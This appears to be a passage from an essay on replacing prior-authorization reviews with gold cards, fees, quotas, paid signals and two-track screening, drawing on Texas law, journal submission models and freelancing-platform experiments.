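Signing a statement that the patient completed six weeks of physical therapy takes seconds, and it could make doctors more reluctant to lie, especially if a false statement carries a penalty. It does not stop doctors from sincerely overestimating the need for a scan, and it does little to stop them from signing whatever their software has written.

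Waiting periods can be imposed without judging the content of a request. Naito (2026) proposes in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions estimate how long each submission would take to review from things a computer can count, such as pages and patent claims. An institution would limit the total it admits, and submissions beyond the limit would wait. Naito argues that hiring reviewers delays an overload only briefly when work grows by a fixed percentage. At 30 percent a year, doubling review capacity delays it by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). The proposal is theoretical, and Naito accepts that waiting can deny people timely access. A two-month wait may be tolerable for a patent but not for a cancer scan.

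### Gold cards

Exemptions for doctors with good records are called gold cards. A 2021 Texas law exempts a doctor from prior authorization for a particular service if the insurer has approved at least 90 percent of the doctor's requests for it. Only 3 percent of the state's clinicians qualified, according to Texas insurance department testimony reported by The Hospitalist.

Texas changed its gold card rules from September 2025. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis H.B. 3812* (2025) explains that insurers must now consider a full year of requests instead of six months, including requests sent to affiliated companies. The doctor must have provided the service at least five times. Insurers can still audit an exempt doctor's past claims, and can withdraw the exemption if fewer than 90 percent of the claims they check were medically necessary.

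Counting more requests also makes the exemption fairer. A doctor with only five requests needs all five approved to reach 90 percent. If each request has a 95 percent chance of approval, the doctor has a 77 percent chance of qualifying. If each has an 80 percent chance, the doctor still has a 33 percent chance of qualifying. With 20 requests, the chances of qualifying are 92 and 21 percent.

A gold card gives doctors whose approval rate is just below 90 percent a strong reason to avoid refusals, so they may drop weak requests. They may also drop sound requests that are hard to prove, or add easy ones. A doctor with 16 approvals out of 20 could reach 90 percent by adding 20 requests that are certain to be approved.

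It is less clear how doctors behave once they are exempt. Ravi Gupta, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, told The Hospitalist that they might become "more indiscriminate". He also worries that large practices are more likely to qualify because they have more staff to get requests approved. MedCity News quotes an executive who says that use and spending sometimes jump after a doctor gets a gold card, but he gave no figures, and his company sells an alternative.

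Insurers have adopted gold cards anyway. The share using them for medical services rose from 32 percent in 2019 to 58 percent in 2022, according to an industry survey cited in the Texas Medical Association's *Shielding the Gold Card Law*. The insurers' association behind the survey argues in *Effective Gold Carding Programs are Based on Evidence and Value for Patients* (2022) that gold cards work best when insurers use them selectively and keep re-evaluating doctors. Its members would have less control under a law like the one in Texas. Better evidence should come from *From Gatekeeping to Audits*, in which Sun, Alpert and Jeon plan to measure what happens when an insurer replaces prior authorization with gold cards and periodic audits.

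### Ten manuscripts and two slots

Fees and quotas both reduce requests, but they select different ones. Lawford compares them in a model of academic journals, now that AI has made papers easier to write. Each author has ten manuscripts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the journal has time to review two per author. It can limit everyone to two, as arXiv does each month, or charge a fee set so that authors submit two each on average.

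Under the quota, authors send their two best manuscripts. If M is the number of manuscripts and K the number of slots, their average quality is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)) = 1 − 3/22 ≈ 0.864

If the fee burdens everyone equally, authors send every manuscript above 0.8, and the average is 0.9. The fee does better because it lets an author with four excellent manuscripts send all four while deterring an author with none from sending any.

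But the same fee can be trivial for a professor with a grant and a serious expense for a student. The professor then sends weaker papers, and the student keeps back good ones. Some authors' work may also be better across the board. Because of the fee, each author holds back a certain share of their own manuscripts, on average. Let σ² be the variance of that share between authors, and let γ be its covariance with how good an author's work generally is. Lawford proves that the quota gives at least as high an average quality if

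σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K) / (M²(M + 1))

With ten manuscripts and two slots, the right-hand side is about 0.0145. If the shares held back are unrelated to how good authors are, the quota does better only if the standard deviation of those shares is at least 0.12. The table applies the formulas to two equally large groups of authors whose work is equally good.

| | Papers from each author who finds the fee light | Papers from each author who finds it heavy | Average quality |
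|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of two | 2 | 2 | 0.864 |
| Fee, equal burden | 2 | 2 | 0.900 |
| Fee, burden 29% heavier for one group | 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Fee, burden 46% heavier for one group | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.844 |

A fee does even worse if the best authors hold back the largest share of their work (γ above zero), and better if they hold back the smallest share.

As authors write more papers, the journal has to raise the fee to keep its workload the same. In another of Lawford's examples, authors have 12 manuscripts each, and the fee is one and a half times as heavy for half of them. That half then submits nothing, and average quality is 0.833 with the fee and 0.885 with the quota. Under a quota, extra manuscripts can't make an author's selection worse, because the author doesn't have to submit them.

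A quota only works if authors can rank their own papers. Lawford cites evidence from a machine learning conference, where authors' rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are worse at judging their chances of acceptance, but a quota doesn't depend on that. In a survey at another conference, authors typically expected a 70 percent chance when the true rate was about 25 percent.

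The model compares the quality of the papers under review and leaves out other benefits, such as using the fees to pay reviewers. Journals can also combine the methods. California Management Review introduced a fee in September 2026 after finding that its limits on submissions were not enough. From January 2027, the Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory will allow each author three submissions a year and no more than two desk rejections, so submitting a weak paper could prevent its author from submitting another one later.

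Quotas suit medicine much less well. An author can put off submitting a third-best paper, but a doctor with five patients who need scans can't order them for only two.

### Paid badges and boosted applications

A reviewer can also learn something from a voluntary payment. After free claims of availability lost their value, the freelancing website let workers rent an "available now" badge for about 30 cents a week. It showed the badges to a random half of 84,425 employers and didn't change the order of the search results. Filippas and colleagues found that employers who could see the badges made 2.63 percent more contracts. Workers without badges weren't worse off overall.

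Workers who rented badges were busier than others, but also more likely to accept invitations. Two years later, workers still received about 50 percent more invitations when they had the badge. That figure is weaker evidence than the experiment, because workers may rent the badge when they would be more in demand anyway.

In *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) tested a system that let workers bid to place their application for a particular job among the top three on the employer's list. Some employers saw the usual list, some saw the new order without explanation, and some saw the new order with a label on the applications that workers had paid to boost.

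Employers who saw the usual list were twice as likely to hire someone who had tried to boost an application as someone who hadn't, evidently because workers boosted their most promising applications. When boosting took effect, it raised the chance of a hire by another 41 percent. About four fifths of this increase came from the higher position and one fifth from the label. An insurer could test a "priority" mark similarly by letting doctors choose it and ignoring it for a random group.

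Boosting helped some workers at the expense of others, because employers didn't hire more people in total. Filippas and colleagues also found no detectable difference in how the jobs turned out. LaMontagne reports in *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* that employers who saw the labels were more likely to rehire the same worker, so there may be some benefit later. An employee of the platform co-wrote both studies under a pen name.

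Other paid signals have failed. In an experiment with 465,000 employers, reported by Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman (2025) in *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?*, a platform moved workers with premium memberships to the top of the search results. Employers became 0.9 percent less likely to hire anyone. On another platform, workers could deposit their own money as a guarantee, which would go to charity if they failed. *When “Signals” Boomerang* found that employers trusted these workers less, and that these workers did perform worse. Hannane (2024), in *Advertising in Online Labor Markets*, found that buyers disliked freelancers' adverts once he allowed for the extra visibility the adverts gave.

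Payment seems to work best when it's tied to a specific choice and a later check makes bluffing pointless. A worker who boosts an unsuitable application still has to get through the interview. Premium membership covers every job, so it is a weak signal about any one of them. An insurer would probably learn even less from a small fee for medical requests, since a clinic that earns $400 from an unnecessary scan would still pay 30 cents to request it.

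### Asking for less from people with strong records

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) question whether everyone should have to submit material that AI can improve. In their model, an employer can see an applicant's work history but has to infer other abilities from something the applicant writes. Some applicants can exaggerate more easily than others, for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job.

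As these differences grow, what applicants write becomes less useful, however well the employer designs the test. In the limit, the best rule for employers and applicants together is to hire on work history alone. When the differences are large but finite, a two-track rule achieves almost all of the remaining benefit. People with strong histories are hired without writing anything, and some of the others can try to qualify by meeting a demanding requirement.

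For example, suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs. An employer who looks only at work history would hire the top 50. Under the two-track rule, the employer might hire the top 47 directly and offer people in the lower half an assignment that about three of them would pass. The assignment has to be hard enough that someone with little ability wouldn't find it worth attempting, even with the best AI.

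The gain can be small. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hiring on history alone produces a value of 1.375 per applicant. When applicants differ widely in their ability to exaggerate, the second track adds roughly 0.01 divided by s, where s measures that difference. The result also depends on work history being hard to fake.

Requiring everyone to write something can place a heavy burden on applicants. Qian and Yu construct a case in which the requirement doesn't change who gets hired, but the effort of meeting it offsets nearly all the benefit of getting the job. The employer has no reason to notice, because applicants do the work.

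An insurer could apply the same idea by approving a scan directly when the record shows a history of cancer or an unexplained fever. Only doctors whose patients had no such finding would need to justify the scan in detail. Many reviews instead require the same form for every patient.

### When to replace nothing

All of these replacements assume that the old review kept out unsound requests. Sometimes it mostly kept out sound ones, as seems to have happened with ADHD drugs in Pennsylvania and perhaps with the addiction medicine buprenorphine-naloxone. A fee or waiting period could keep out the same patients.

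The insurer in the worked example can decide about each part of its review separately. With the same reviewers in place, dropping the form allows 18 more sound scans and 5 more unsound ones per 1,000 patients. If each unsound scan wastes $500, the form saves $2,500, but filling in 100 forms at $20 each costs $2,000, leaving a net saving of $500. The form is worth keeping only if losing a sound scan harms a patient by less than about $28, after subtracting the price of the scan. That is unlikely, so the insurer should drop the form without replacing it.
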